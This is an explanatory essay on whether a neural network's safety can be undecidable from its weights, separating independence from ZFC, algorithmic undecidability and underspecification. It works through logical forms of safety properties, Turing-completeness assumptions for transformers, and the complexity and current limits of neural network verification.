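# Can the safety of a neural network be undecidable from its weights?

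## Three meanings of "undecidable"

A neural network is a mathematical function that chains together many simple operations, mostly multiplications and additions. Its weights are the stored numbers used in those operations. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its job well enough, and after that they usually stay fixed. The weights and the architecture, which specifies the operations and their order, together determine what the network computes. A large language model has billions of weights. Its developers can read them all, but this doesn't tell them how the model will respond to a request nobody has tried.

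"Undecidable" has at least three meanings here, and a claim that is true under one can be false or even meaningless under another. ZFC, the standard set of axioms in mathematics, neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, and some mathematicians have responded by looking for new axioms. The safety of a trained network might have a similar status, in that its weights determine whether it is safe but no proof can establish the answer either way. If so, perhaps developers could reasonably adopt safety as an extra axiom. Both suggestions depend on which meaning of "undecidable" is used.

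### Weights, systems and specifications

A network needs other software to act. A language model, for example, only assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Other software picks a piece according to a decoding rule, trims long conversations to fit the model's context, and may pass some of the output to tools such as a browser or a command line. The number format also matters, because computers round numbers, and different rounding can change which piece is picked when two are almost equally likely. "System" means the network together with all of this, so the same weights can behave differently in two different systems.

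A behavioural safety property is a condition on what a system does, regardless of how it works internally. For example, an assistant that tidies up files on a company's computers might be required never to issue a command to delete a file outside its assigned folder. If two systems respond identically to every input, either both have this property or neither does, even if their weights are very different.

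The company will also have a specification, the written requirements that the assistant should meet. These might be to free up disk space, keep files that people still use, and leave everything outside the folder alone. Because people write the specification and training produces the weights, a system can fail to meet its specification, and it can also do things every day that the specification doesn't cover.

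### Theories and their models

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with rules of proof. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. A computer can check whether a given list is a proof.

The theory of groups is a small example. A group is a collection of things with an operation, usually written as multiplication, that combines any two of them into another. The axioms require that (a·b)·c always equals a·(b·c), that some element leaves everything unchanged when combined with it, and that every element has an inverse that undoes it. These axioms do not settle whether a·b always equals b·a. The integers with addition satisfy all the axioms, and the order makes no difference. The symmetries of an equilateral triangle satisfy them too, but rotating the triangle by 120 degrees and then flipping it over gives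 a different result from flipping first and then rotating.

Logicians call each of these structures a model of the theory, a use of the word unrelated to trained networks. Because the rules of proof never lead from truth to falsehood, anything provable from the axioms holds in every model. The triangle therefore rules out a proof that multiplication always commutes, and the whole numbers rule out a proof that it sometimes fails to. This makes the statement that multiplication commutes independent of the group axioms. Conversely, any statement true in every model has a proof from the axioms, by the completeness theorem, which *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) summarises. So for theories of this kind, a statement is independent exactly when it is true in some models and false in others.

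A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency is a minimum requirement, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement. Soundness is a stronger requirement, since a sound theory proves only true statements. This makes sense only if the theory has a definite subject, as arithmetic has the ordinary whole numbers. Engineers also call a checking program sound if it certifies only systems that have the property being checked.

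### The continuum hypothesis

In 1874 Georg Cantor showed that nobody can pair off the real numbers (all the points on a line) with the natural numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, so infinite sets come in more than one size. The continuum hypothesis (CH) is the claim that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Cantor could neither prove nor refute it, and David Hilbert put it first on his list of problems for the twentieth century.

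Two results explained the failure. Kurt Gödel showed between 1938 and 1940 that ZFC cannot refute CH, by constructing a model of ZFC in which CH holds. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove CH either, using a new technique, forcing, to construct models in which CH fails. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent, because an inconsistent ZFC would prove every statement, including CH and its negation. The argument works the same way as the one about groups, but the models were much harder to find.

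There is still no agreement on what to conclude from this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* recounts, pluralists such as Cohen held that the independence results settled the matter, since one may add either CH or its negation as an axiom and there is no further question about which is correct. Gödel thought the results showed only that the existing axioms were too weak. He proposed adding large cardinal axioms, which assert that certain enormous sets exist. These have settled many other independent questions, but the standard ones cannot settle CH. Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke (2026), in *Large infinities and definable sets*, describe finding compelling new axioms as one of the central goals of set theory today.

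### Incompleteness and the halting problem

CH is one statement that one theory leaves open. Gödel had already proved in 1931 that some gaps are unavoidable. His first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, covers any consistent theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can recognise. Every such theory leaves some statement in its own language neither proved nor refuted. Adding that statement as an axiom produces a larger theory that has a gap of its own.

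The second incompleteness theorem concerns one statement in particular. No consistent theory of this kind (with slightly more arithmetic) can prove its own consistency.

These theorems concern only what a particular theory can derive. People often take them to show that some truths are beyond all proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* calls a misunderstanding. Any statement is provable in some theory, if only in one that takes it as an axiom. In a less trivial example, Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, proved the consistency of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, inside the type theory of the proof assistant Lean, whose users can check the proof by machine. The second theorem permits this because the proof takes place in a different theory. A sceptic about ZF may be equally sceptical about Lean's type theory.

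The second theorem also shows that a consistent theory can be unsound. Suppose someone adds to ZFC the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, this axiom is false, but the enlarged theory is still consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof within ZFC that ZFC is consistent, which the theorem rules out. So the fact that a statement can be added without contradiction is not evidence that it is true, and this also applies to the statement that a system is safe.

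Alan Turing's halting theorem of 1936 is about computation. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. The answer is still obvious for many individual programs.

### One word for different claims

A single statement is independent of a particular theory if that theory neither proves nor refutes it. A claim of independence is incomplete unless it specifies the theory.

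In the algorithmic sense, a family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every question in it correctly. An example is the family of all questions of the form "does program p halt on input x?".

Under this definition, a single question can never be undecidable. Suppose the question is whether one particular file assistant ever issues a forbidden delete command. Either a program that just prints YES or one that just prints NO gives the right answer. An algorithm that answers the question correctly therefore exists, "even if one might not know *which* algorithm it is", as Poonen puts it. The same argument applies to any finite number of questions. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper, assigns one answer-printing program to each of the 2^n possible lists of answers to n questions, and one of those programs must be right. For a company that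 has trained 40 networks, there are about a trillion such lists. The safety of those 40 networks is decidable in this sense, but that doesn't tell the company which of them are safe.

This follows directly from the definition, which requires only that a correct algorithm exist. So someone who says that *this* network's safety is undecidable must mean something else. They may mean that some theory does not settle the question, that the specification does not cover it, or, probably quite often, that nobody has a practical way to answer it.

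Infinite families can be decidable in an equally unhelpful way. In *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, Shiraishi (2026) studied square grids of quantum particles whose neighbours all interact by the same rules. Such a grid is frustration-free if a single state brings every interaction to its lowest energy, and the question is whether this holds for grids of every size. Let d be the dimension of one particle, roughly the number of distinct states it has. Shiraishi proved that for each fixed d there is some finite size L(d) such that if the interactions are frustration-free on a grid of that size, they are frustration-free on all grids. One finite calculation then gives the answer, so the family is decidable even though it contains infinitely many interactions.

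Yet Shiraishi also constructed a particular set of interactions for which, if ZFC is consistent, the set is frustration-free but ZFC cannot prove that it is. The two results are compatible because no algorithm computes a valid cutoff for every d. At the dimension of the unprovable example, ZFC proves that a cutoff exists but does not prove that any particular number is a valid cutoff.

In the other direction, an undecidable family of questions leads to statements that a theory can neither prove nor disprove. Poonen gives a short argument for this. Take an undecidable family and a theory whose axioms a program can list. Suppose another program turns each question i into a statement Yᵢ, so that a proof of Yᵢ guarantees the answer yes and a proof of its negation guarantees the answer no. A computer can then search through all the theory's proofs until it finds a proof of Yᵢ or of its negation.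 If that search always ended, it would be an algorithm for the whole family, and no such algorithm exists. So the theory must leave some Yᵢ open. It must leave infinitely many open, because a programmer could write in the answers to a finite number of exceptions by hand. In principle, one can even compute a specific example. But the argument gives no reason to think that a particular question someone cares about is among the open ones.

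A behaviour can also be underdetermined, which means that some systems that meet the specification show it and others do not. The file assistant's specification does not mention whether it should ask before deleting something inside its folder, so an assistant that asks and one that does not both comply. Similarly, the group axioms do not settle whether the group operation commutes. Whole numbers under addition and the symmetries of a triangle both satisfy the axioms, but the operation commutes only for the whole numbers. A system with particular weights is like the triangle's symmetries, for which the question has a definite answer. The gap in the specification leaves open what the assistant should do, which is a separate question from what an assistant with particular weights does. Adding a sentence to the specification can close the gap.

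Writers use "undecidable" both for independence and for the lack of an algorithm, and in loose talk it can also mean an incomplete specification. The well-known machine learning paper *Learnability can be undecidable* (Ben-David et al., 2019) uses the word for the independence result it proves, which is tied to the size of the continuum. *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms* (Taylor, 2019) restates that result, using "independent" for what ZFC does not settle and "undecidable" for what no Turing machine can answer. *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) reports the labels "Gödel undecidability" and "Turing undecidability" from work by Matthias Caro. Logicians also call a whole theory undecidable when no algorithm can tell which statements are its theorems. *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (Hart, 2019) objects to a commentary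 in *Nature* that described the continuum hypothesis as a paradox and confused it with the incompleteness theorems.

Taylor's usage is the clearest, with "underdetermined" added for gaps in a specification. With the words apart, anyone who hears that a network's safety is undecidable can examine the claim in order:

1. Write the safety property as an exact mathematical statement about a named system, including its number format, decoding rule, context handling and tools.
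2. Check whether the question is finite. If the system can only ever meet finitely many situations, a long enough computation would answer it.
3. If the claim is about all networks or all programs, see what Rice's theorem, a relative of the halting theorem about the behaviour of programs, does and does not exclude.
4. If the claim is about one system, ask which theory fails to settle it, and ask for the proof of independence.
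5. Compare the statement with CH. In particular, find out whether its truth could differ from one model of set theory to another, as the truth of CH does.
6. Look at whether the specification settles the behaviour at all.
7. Only then decide whether assuming the property is reasonable, and what else one could do without a proof.

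## Writing the safety property down as a mathematical statement

The file assistant must never issue a command to delete a file outside its folder. To prove that it never will, we need to define this rule more precisely. Do the inputs include only what employees type, or also text in the files the assistant reads? How long can a run last? Does the assistant break this rule if it writes a script that deletes such a file when somebody runs it a week later? Different answers give different mathematical statements, some much easier to prove or disprove than others.

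Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, give a standard way to make these choices. They model a program as a machine that reads an input and produces a sequence of observable events from a fixed list. The simplest policies forbid a set of events, and a program satisfies such a policy if no input leads to any of them. In their example, the forbidden events are writes to cells 0 to 511 of the machine's memory, which represent the boot sector of a hard disk. For the assistant, the forbidden events would be delete commands with a path outside the folder. This policy would miss the script unless the list of events also covers writing scripts.

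The input can be infinitely long, since an assistant may receive messages for as long as it runs. Allowing infinite inputs doesn't change whether a forbidden event can happen, because the assistant has read only a finite part of its input by the time one does.

### Reading off the logical form

Given these choices, a computer can always determine whether a forbidden event happens when program P runs on input x for s steps, because it only has to run P for s steps and check. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses Viol(P, x, s) to mean that such an event happens.

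To make a statement about all runs, we put quantifiers in front of a checkable relation like this one. The symbol ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every" and ¬ means "not".

- A Σ1 statement claims that some example passes a check. "The assistant sometimes issues a forbidden command" is ∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s). If it is true, an input and a number of steps are enough to prove it, since anyone can rerun the assistant and see.
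- A Π1 statement claims that no counterexample exists. "The assistant never issues a forbidden command" is ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s). One bad run refutes it, but good runs don't prove it unless somebody knows that they cover every case.
- A Π2 statement claims that for every case there is an example. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is ∀x ∃s Answer(P, x, s), where Answer(P, x, s) means that P has answered request x by step s. No finite run refutes this, because a request that is still waiting after a million steps may get its answer later.

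The subscript counts blocks of quantifiers. Two of the same kind in a row count as one block, because a single number can encode a pair of numbers. A quantifier with a known limit, such as "for every s up to 1,000", does not count, because a computer can check the cases one by one.

Arithmetic has statements of the same forms. "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is Π1, because a single exception would refute it and a computer could check that exception. "There are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2" is Π2, because it means that for every number n there is such a pair above n. For a program p, "p halts on input x" is Σ1 and "p halts on every input" is Π2.

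A statement's form depends on how it is written, and an equivalent statement may be simpler. Suppose the assistant accepts messages of at most 200 characters, reads nothing else and always stops after 1,000 steps. "It never issues a forbidden command" still looks like a Π1 statement, but it is equivalent to a finite list of checks. Anyone calling a safety property Π1 should therefore first look for limits that the wording leaves out.

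### "Never" and "eventually"

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes a related classification from software engineering. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states (if the program stops, its last state repeats forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its executions are in the set.

A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, as in "never deletes a file outside the folder". Formally, every execution that violates the property has a finite beginning whose continuations all violate it too. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls this beginning a bad prefix. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, as in "every request eventually gets an answer". Formally, every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that satisfies the property.

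A safety property can't require that anything happen, so a switched-off assistant satisfies the rule about deletions. If a liveness property has no deadline, no test can show that the assistant violates it. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property. For example, the bad prefix for "every request gets an answer within 1,000 steps" is a request followed by 1,000 steps without an answer.

Many requirements combine a safety property with a liveness property. For example, a program is totally correct if it never stops with a wrong result and does eventually stop. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The split is useful because the two parts need different kinds of proof.

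Safety corresponds to Π1 and liveness to Π2 for simple requirements, but not in general. A safety property only requires that a bad prefix exist for each violation, whereas a Π1 statement also needs an algorithm that recognises the prefix. For example, the requirement that a coding assistant never output a program that runs forever is a safety property, since nothing can repair the run once such a program is out. Yet a computer cannot in general recognise the violation. The property is Π2 because it requires that, for every input and every program the assistant outputs, there is a step at which that program stops.

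A requirement can also be Π1 without being a safety property in this sense. Hamlen and colleagues point out that policies about information flow concern the whole set of possible runs, not each run separately. Suppose the assistant's replies must not depend on the contents of a confidential payroll file. No single run can violate this requirement, but if the system has no randomness, two runs that differ only in the payroll file and produce different replies are a finite, checkable counterexample. The requirement is therefore Π1 for such a system.

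### Safety as Π1, an exploit as Σ1

Kang and Kim apply this classification to computer security. An attacker wants to show that a program is unsafe, which is a Σ1 statement, and one working exploit proves it. The defender wants to show that no exploit exists, which is a Π1 statement. A mathematician looking for a proof is in the attacker's position, because "this sentence has a proof" is also Σ1. In all three cases, an AI model can propose candidate exploits or proofs and a reliable program can check them. One success is conclusive for the attacker or the mathematician, but the defender only collects failed attacks, which don't prove that no exploit exists.

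A better search doesn't remove this limitation. Kang and Kim consider a search that uses any program to propose attacks and any rule for when to give up. If no algorithm correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe, the search gives up on infinitely many unsafe programs without finding an attack. If it missed only finitely many, someone could add those by hand and get an algorithm that sorts every program correctly. For a particular program, though, the failed attacks may have covered every possibility.

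A proof can cover infinitely many runs without checking each one. The usual method is to find an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, stays true after every step, and rules out a violation. Suppose a short filter program checks the assistant's commands and discards any delete command with a path outside the folder. "No forbidden command has passed the filter" is then an invariant, and proving it requires analyzing the filter but not the network's billions of weights. The invariant implies the safety property only if no command can bypass the filter.

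Kang and Kim stress that such a proof concerns a mathematical model of the system. It applies to the deployed system only if Viol captures what people mean by a violation and the model includes every channel the real system has. Both conditions depend on how well somebody did the first step, and no theorem guarantees them.

They qualify their claim that safety is Π1. A real machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so in principle one could decide its safety by checking every state it can reach, and Turing's halting theorem does not strictly apply. They still treat the safety of real systems as Π1, because nobody can check so many states and the defender's list of tests is never complete. This is a good reason for defenders to look for a proof instead of relying on more tests. But it doesn't support the claim that ZFC leaves a system's safety open, which requires quantifiers with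 no limit, because 2^n is a limit however large n is.

### What surrounds the network

The same weights can give a finite question or an unlimited one, depending on the rest of the system. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) describes a language model in use as a fixed system with three parts, (T, D, C). T is the network, a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) that reads a window of at most N tokens, or pieces of text. D is the decoding rule. C is the context manager, which stores the text so far and selects what goes into the window at the next step.

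Whether a network can satisfy a property can depend on D. Language models usually compute their probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token a probability above zero. If D picks tokens at random with these probabilities, any token can come up, so "never outputs token B" is false for practically every network, unless rounding turns some probabilities into zero. If D always picks the most likely token, the property may well be true.

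C determines how much the system can remember. In one common method, when the text fills the window, the network writes a summary that replaces it. The system then remembers only what fits in the window. Cui and colleagues prove that such a system can do no more than a machine with a constant amount of memory, however long the input is. For example, it cannot recognise palindromes of every length or check additions of arbitrarily long binary numbers.

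Another method is appending, in which the network reads the first N tokens of the stored text, and C adds the new token to the end and deletes the first token. The text never gets longer than the original input, so memory is proportional to the input's length. Cui and colleagues show that this method can also simulate any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that uses linear memory, even if the network reads only two tokens at a time.

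With richer context handling, the system can become Turing-complete, meaning that suitable versions of it can carry out any computation a computer program can, given enough time and memory. One way to do this is to give the network memory it can read and write without limit. If C can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the network is.

These differences change what it takes to check that a system never outputs B. For a system that summarises, a finite computation can settle the claim, even though it covers inputs of every length and so looks like Π1. The system has finitely many memory states, so one can search for a route from the starting state to a state that produces B. For a system that appends, a finite computation can settle the claim for any single input, since a run on that input must eventually repeat itself. But longer inputs allow longer runs, so no single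 limit on run length covers all inputs. With unlimited memory, even a run on one short input may go on forever without repeating.

### What the Turing-completeness proofs assume

Several papers prove that transformers are Turing-complete, but all of these proofs require something to grow without limit. People sometimes cite the papers as evidence that nobody can decide what a language model will do.

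Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, keep the number of parameters and their precision fixed. They use the window as a queue that stores the simulated machine's memory. At each step the oldest token drops out and a new one joins at the end, so the window has to grow with the amount of memory the computation needs. They prove that, on inputs of length n, transformers with a window of length s(n) solve exactly the same problems as Turing machines with memory proportional to s(n), as long as s(n) is at least n. Earlier proofs needed a window that grew with the running time, which can be far larger than the memory. When the window grows, the only other change is to the positional encoding, the numbers that indicate how far back each token is.

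Their proof also replaces softmax with hardmax, which puts all the attention on the earlier tokens with the highest score. *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption. Its network simulates a machine that stores numbers in counters, and it computes each counter's value by counting certain tokens in its own earlier output. The window must therefore include all of that output, so it grows with every step. For general inputs, the construction also needs a particular positional encoding, without which it can't even recognise palindromes.

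Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) report in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that the construction in the softmax proof needs exponentially more steps than the machine it simulates, and numerical precision that grows in proportion to the simulated running time. Their own construction is closer to the models in use. It keeps softmax, and they argue that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens. But the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the time limit, so a longer computation may need a larger network. They also analyse a version that summarises its context, where the network grows with the logarithm of the memory limit instead. This is consistent with the constant-memory result for summarising, which keeps the network fixed.

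Cui and colleagues argue that proofs with growing windows or growing precision don't establish that any fixed system is Turing-complete. They compare these proofs to having a different electronic circuit for every input length, which doesn't make any single circuit universal. Li and Wang could reply that their parameters stay the same. For a safety claim, though, the window is part of the system, and a system with a longer window may produce outputs that the original never would.

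The proofs also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them or that any particular trained network behaves like a universal computer.

### One network, four statements

A small example shows how much depends on the system. Suppose a network has a vocabulary of 100 tokens and a two-token window, so there are 10,000 possible windows. The decoding rule always picks the most likely token. Cui and colleagues prove that a transformer with a two-token window can compute any function from two tokens to one, so the network can serve as the rule table of a small Turing machine, M. The first token in the window encodes M's current state and the second encodes the symbol it is reading. The output token encodes M's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. Suppose also that the network outputs B exactly when M halts, and that users can type symbols but not states.

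The property is "never outputs token B", and there are at least three ways to read it:

- (a) One forward pass. The network runs once on a window, and the claim covers all 10,000 windows.
- (b) A fixed window. The network runs in a loop, and the context manager keeps only the latest two tokens. There are only 10,000 possible windows, so a run must return to an earlier window within 10,000 steps and then go round in circles. If B hasn't appeared by then, it never will.
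- (c) A loop with unlimited external memory. The context manager writes M's symbols into memory, moves to the next cell and shows the network the new state and symbol. The system now simulates M, and the claim is that M never halts, whatever the input.

Reading (d) keeps the loop with unlimited memory, but B now marks a finished answer, so the user wants B to appear. "Answers every request" then means that M halts on every input. In the table, out(w) is the token the network produces on window w, and tok(x, s) is the token the system produces at step s on input x.

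| Reading | Statement | Logical form |
|---|---|---|
| (a) One forward pass | For each of the 10,000 windows w, out(w) ≠ B | Finite list of checks |
| (b) Fixed window | For every allowed prompt x and every s up to 10,000, tok(x, s) ≠ B | Finite list of checks |
| (c) Loop with unlimited memory | ∀x ∀s tok(x, s) ≠ B | Π1 |
| (d) "Answers every request" in that loop | ∀x ∃s tok(x, s) = B | Π2 |

For a single forward pass, 10,000 runs of this network are enough to decide whether it will ever output B. A real language model has vastly more windows, so the check takes far more computation, but its logical form is the same. The usual error is to apply a theorem about the loop with unlimited memory to a single forward pass. The mistaken argument is that transformers are Turing-complete and no algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine halts, so nobody can decide whether this network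 will ever output B. Those premises concern systems whose memory can grow, so the conclusion doesn't follow for a single forward pass.

If no window makes the network output B in a single forward pass, then none of the loops ever outputs B either, because every step of a loop is a forward pass on some window. The reverse doesn't hold. In the example, some window produces B (as long as M has a halting rule), but the loop with memory reaches such a window if and only if M halts.

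People can also make the opposite error of testing the network only on prompts that users can type and concluding that the whole system is safe. In the example, users can type only symbols, and the network need not produce B on any window with two symbols. But the loop with memory can still build a window that contains a state and makes the network produce B.

The real file assistant has a finite disk, so unlimited memory is an idealisation. It can be useful, since a proof of the Π1 statement would cover disks of every size. But a counterexample that needs more storage than the company owns does not threaten the company's files. A proof that ZFC cannot settle the idealised statement would show that the statement is true. If it were false, some finite run would violate it, and checking that run step by step would give a refutation in ZFC.

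## Deciding properties of a fixed, finite network

One algorithm can decide any claim about the outputs of any system that has a fixed number format, a maximum input length and a limit on its steps. Given the system, its limits and the claim, the algorithm runs the system on every possible input and checks the results. If the decoding rule picks tokens at random, the algorithm also goes through every token the rule could pick. There are finitely many cases to check, so this family of questions is decidable.

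None of these questions can be independent of ZFC either, because the check amounts to a proof. Each run is a series of additions, multiplications and comparisons, and each step is a fact such as 17 × 3 = 51. Robinson arithmetic, a theory with the basic rules for adding and multiplying whole numbers but no principle of induction, proves every such fact, even though it is too weak to prove that x + y = y + x for all x and y. If no run violates the property, the computations together prove that the network is safe, and if one does, that run proves that it isn't. These proofs also work in ZFC.

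A consistent theory that includes Robinson arithmetic proves the correct answers to these questions even if some of its axioms are false. It proves each correct answer by the same computations, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved a wrong one. For example, if ZFC is consistent, then ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" proves the false statement that ZFC contains a contradiction, but it still proves the correct answer about every bounded system.

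### The size of the check

This argument does not limit the length of the proof. A network that recognises handwritten digits typically takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels, so there are 256^784, or about 10^1888, possible images. If a trillion computers had each checked a trillion images per second since the Big Bang, they would have checked fewer than 10^42 images. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million tokens has 10^5,000,000 possible full windows.

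Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier with access only to inputs and outputs must, in the worst case, try on the order of all the inputs, since any input it skips could be the one that violates the property. To do better, a verifier has to look at the weights or use some other known structure.

### Why ReLU networks are hard to verify

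Many networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The rest of a ReLU network only multiplies by weights and adds. Once we know which ReLUs receive a positive number, the network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small example with two inputs and three ReLUs. Its output is

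ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

Suppose the output must never be less than x₁. The last two terms always add to x₂. If x₁ is greater than x₂, the first term is x₁ − x₂ and the output is x₁. Otherwise the first term is zero and the output is x₂, which is at least x₁. These two cases prove the property for all of the infinitely many pairs of real numbers.

A network with k ReLUs has up to 2^k combinations of active and inactive units. For each combination, linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can quickly check whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output. But a network with 300 ReLUs can have about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

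Deciding whether some allowed input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is in NP because a yes answer has a short proof. Once we are told which ReLUs are active, only one linear problem is left to solve. Every other problem in NP also reduces to this one. Bollig shows this by reducing 3SAT to it, where 3SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or X₃".

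The reduction turns the list into a network. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1, so it computes the clause. For "not X₁", the network uses 1 − x₁ in place of x₁. It then adds up the values of the clauses, and the sum equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause is true.

The inputs are real numbers, so the network must also rule out values such as 0.3. For each variable x, it has an extra output, ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5, which is zero only if x is 0 or 1. We call an output forbidden if the sum equals the number of clauses and all the extra outputs are zero. The network can produce a forbidden output if and only if the clauses have a solution.

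A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody knows such an algorithm, and most computer scientists think none exists. A bad input is a short proof that a network is unsafe, but some safe networks have no short proof of safety unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. This difference resembles the one between Σ1 and Π1 statements.

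### What current verifiers can do

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many networks are easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's input over a whole region of network inputs. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative in that region, the tool doesn't need to split that ReLU into two cases. If the bounds are too loose to settle the property, it splits the problem and computes tighter bounds for each part.

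One of the older benchmarks contains 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, while the 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds per property. Another benchmark uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and its properties cover changes ranging from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers are much smaller. Their designers cut them down to two or three layers to make them verifiable, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

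Tests on six image classifiers trained for provable robustness illustrate the current limits. Each task was to check whether a small change to one test image could change the network's answer. With 1,000 seconds per task, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks, or about 5%. For one of the networks, it ran out of time on 14% of tasks.

These tasks cover a tiny region around one image, whereas the rule about deletions covers everything the file assistant might ever read. Some properties in the contest do cover an entire bounded input space, but they are for control problems with two to six dimensions. The contest also has a chatbot benchmark, which includes the task of recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its networks are small classifiers with 128 hidden units, which could filter the inputs to a language model, but the check does not cover the language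 model itself.

Verifiers can have bugs too. One benchmark tests for them with the kind of reduction described above, encoding 100 random 3SAT problems with known answers as ReLU networks. In the contest, a verifier gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one.

### Transformers

For transformers, several results show how the difficulty depends on the limits. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given encoder, which reads a whole input and gives one answer, accepts at least one input. If "accepts" means "does something forbidden", an encoder is unsafe exactly when it accepts at least one input.

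With a maximum input length n, the question is decidable. For sufficiently expressive encoders, it is NP-complete if n is written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if n is written in binary. The number of inputs to check is the same in both notations, but complexity theory measures running time against the length of the question, which includes n. In unary, a limit of one million takes a million strokes, so the question is at least as long as any input it covers. In binary, the same limit takes 20 digits, so the inputs can be exponentially longer than the question. NEXPTIME-complete problems are among the hardest problems whose yes answers can be checked in exponential time, and no polynomial-time algorithm solves them, even if one exists for every problem in NP.

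Without limits on input length or precision, the question is undecidable for some classes of encoders. Fixed-width arithmetic, in which every number has the same limited number of bits, makes it decidable even for inputs of any length. Suppose the positional encoding repeats after a certain number of positions, as many common ones do. Attention with limited precision can make only a limited number of distinctions, so every very long accepted input contains a stretch that can be removed without changing the result. Therefore, if the encoder accepts any input, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in a polynomial of the encoder's size. An algorithm doesn't need to search beyond that length, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME.

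Sälzer and colleagues prove that the problem stays decidable with arbitrary positional encodings. A position number with b bits must eventually return to zero or stay at its largest value, so the encoding still repeats. They show that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard in this more general case, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME. Their hardness proofs use hardmax attention, and they leave open whether the results hold for softmax.

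Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, study a different simplification, unique-hard attention, in which each position takes information from exactly one position. For these transformers, deciding whether one accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete. An algorithm can decide this with an exponential amount of memory, and every algorithm needs that much in the worst case.

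The proof uses transformers that are small but accept only enormous inputs. Such an input is a complete log of a machine that counts from zero to the largest number with 2^n binary digits. Each entry in the log records the contents of one memory cell and has the cell's n-digit address. To check an entry, the transformer attends to the most recent earlier entry with the same address, which shows what the cell contained one step before. The transformer's size grows polynomially with n, but the shortest input it accepts has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, this is more than 10^308.

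If accepting an input means issuing a forbidden command, then this network issues one on some input, but never on an input that fits in a window of a million tokens or that a real computer could store.

The shortest accepted inputs can be so much longer here because attention can pick out the most recent match. The encoders with repeating positional encodings that Sälzer and colleagues study can't do this, because they spread their attention over all positions with equal scores.

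These are deliberately designed worst cases, and Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn such compact representations. They suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode large counters and may be easier to verify. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) have some success with small programs in C-RASP, a language that models what transformers can compute, in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*. No algorithm can verify all C-RASP programs, but their tool took at most 300 seconds on each benchmark, including the time to learn the program from examples.

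### Real numbers and the exponential function

Verifiers usually treat inputs and intermediate results as real numbers. This turns a finite question into one about infinitely many inputs, but the question remains decidable for ReLU networks with rational weights. Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides every statement about real numbers using only addition, multiplication, comparison, logical connectives and quantifiers over the reals. Bollig shows how to translate a ReLU network into this language, one ReLU at a time, without multiplying two variables. The translation also covers more complicated properties, such as whether two networks classify every input the same way.

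Independence does not arise here either, because the standard axioms for this part of real arithmetic are enough to prove or disprove every statement in its language. By contrast, the theory of the whole numbers with the same operations is undecidable.

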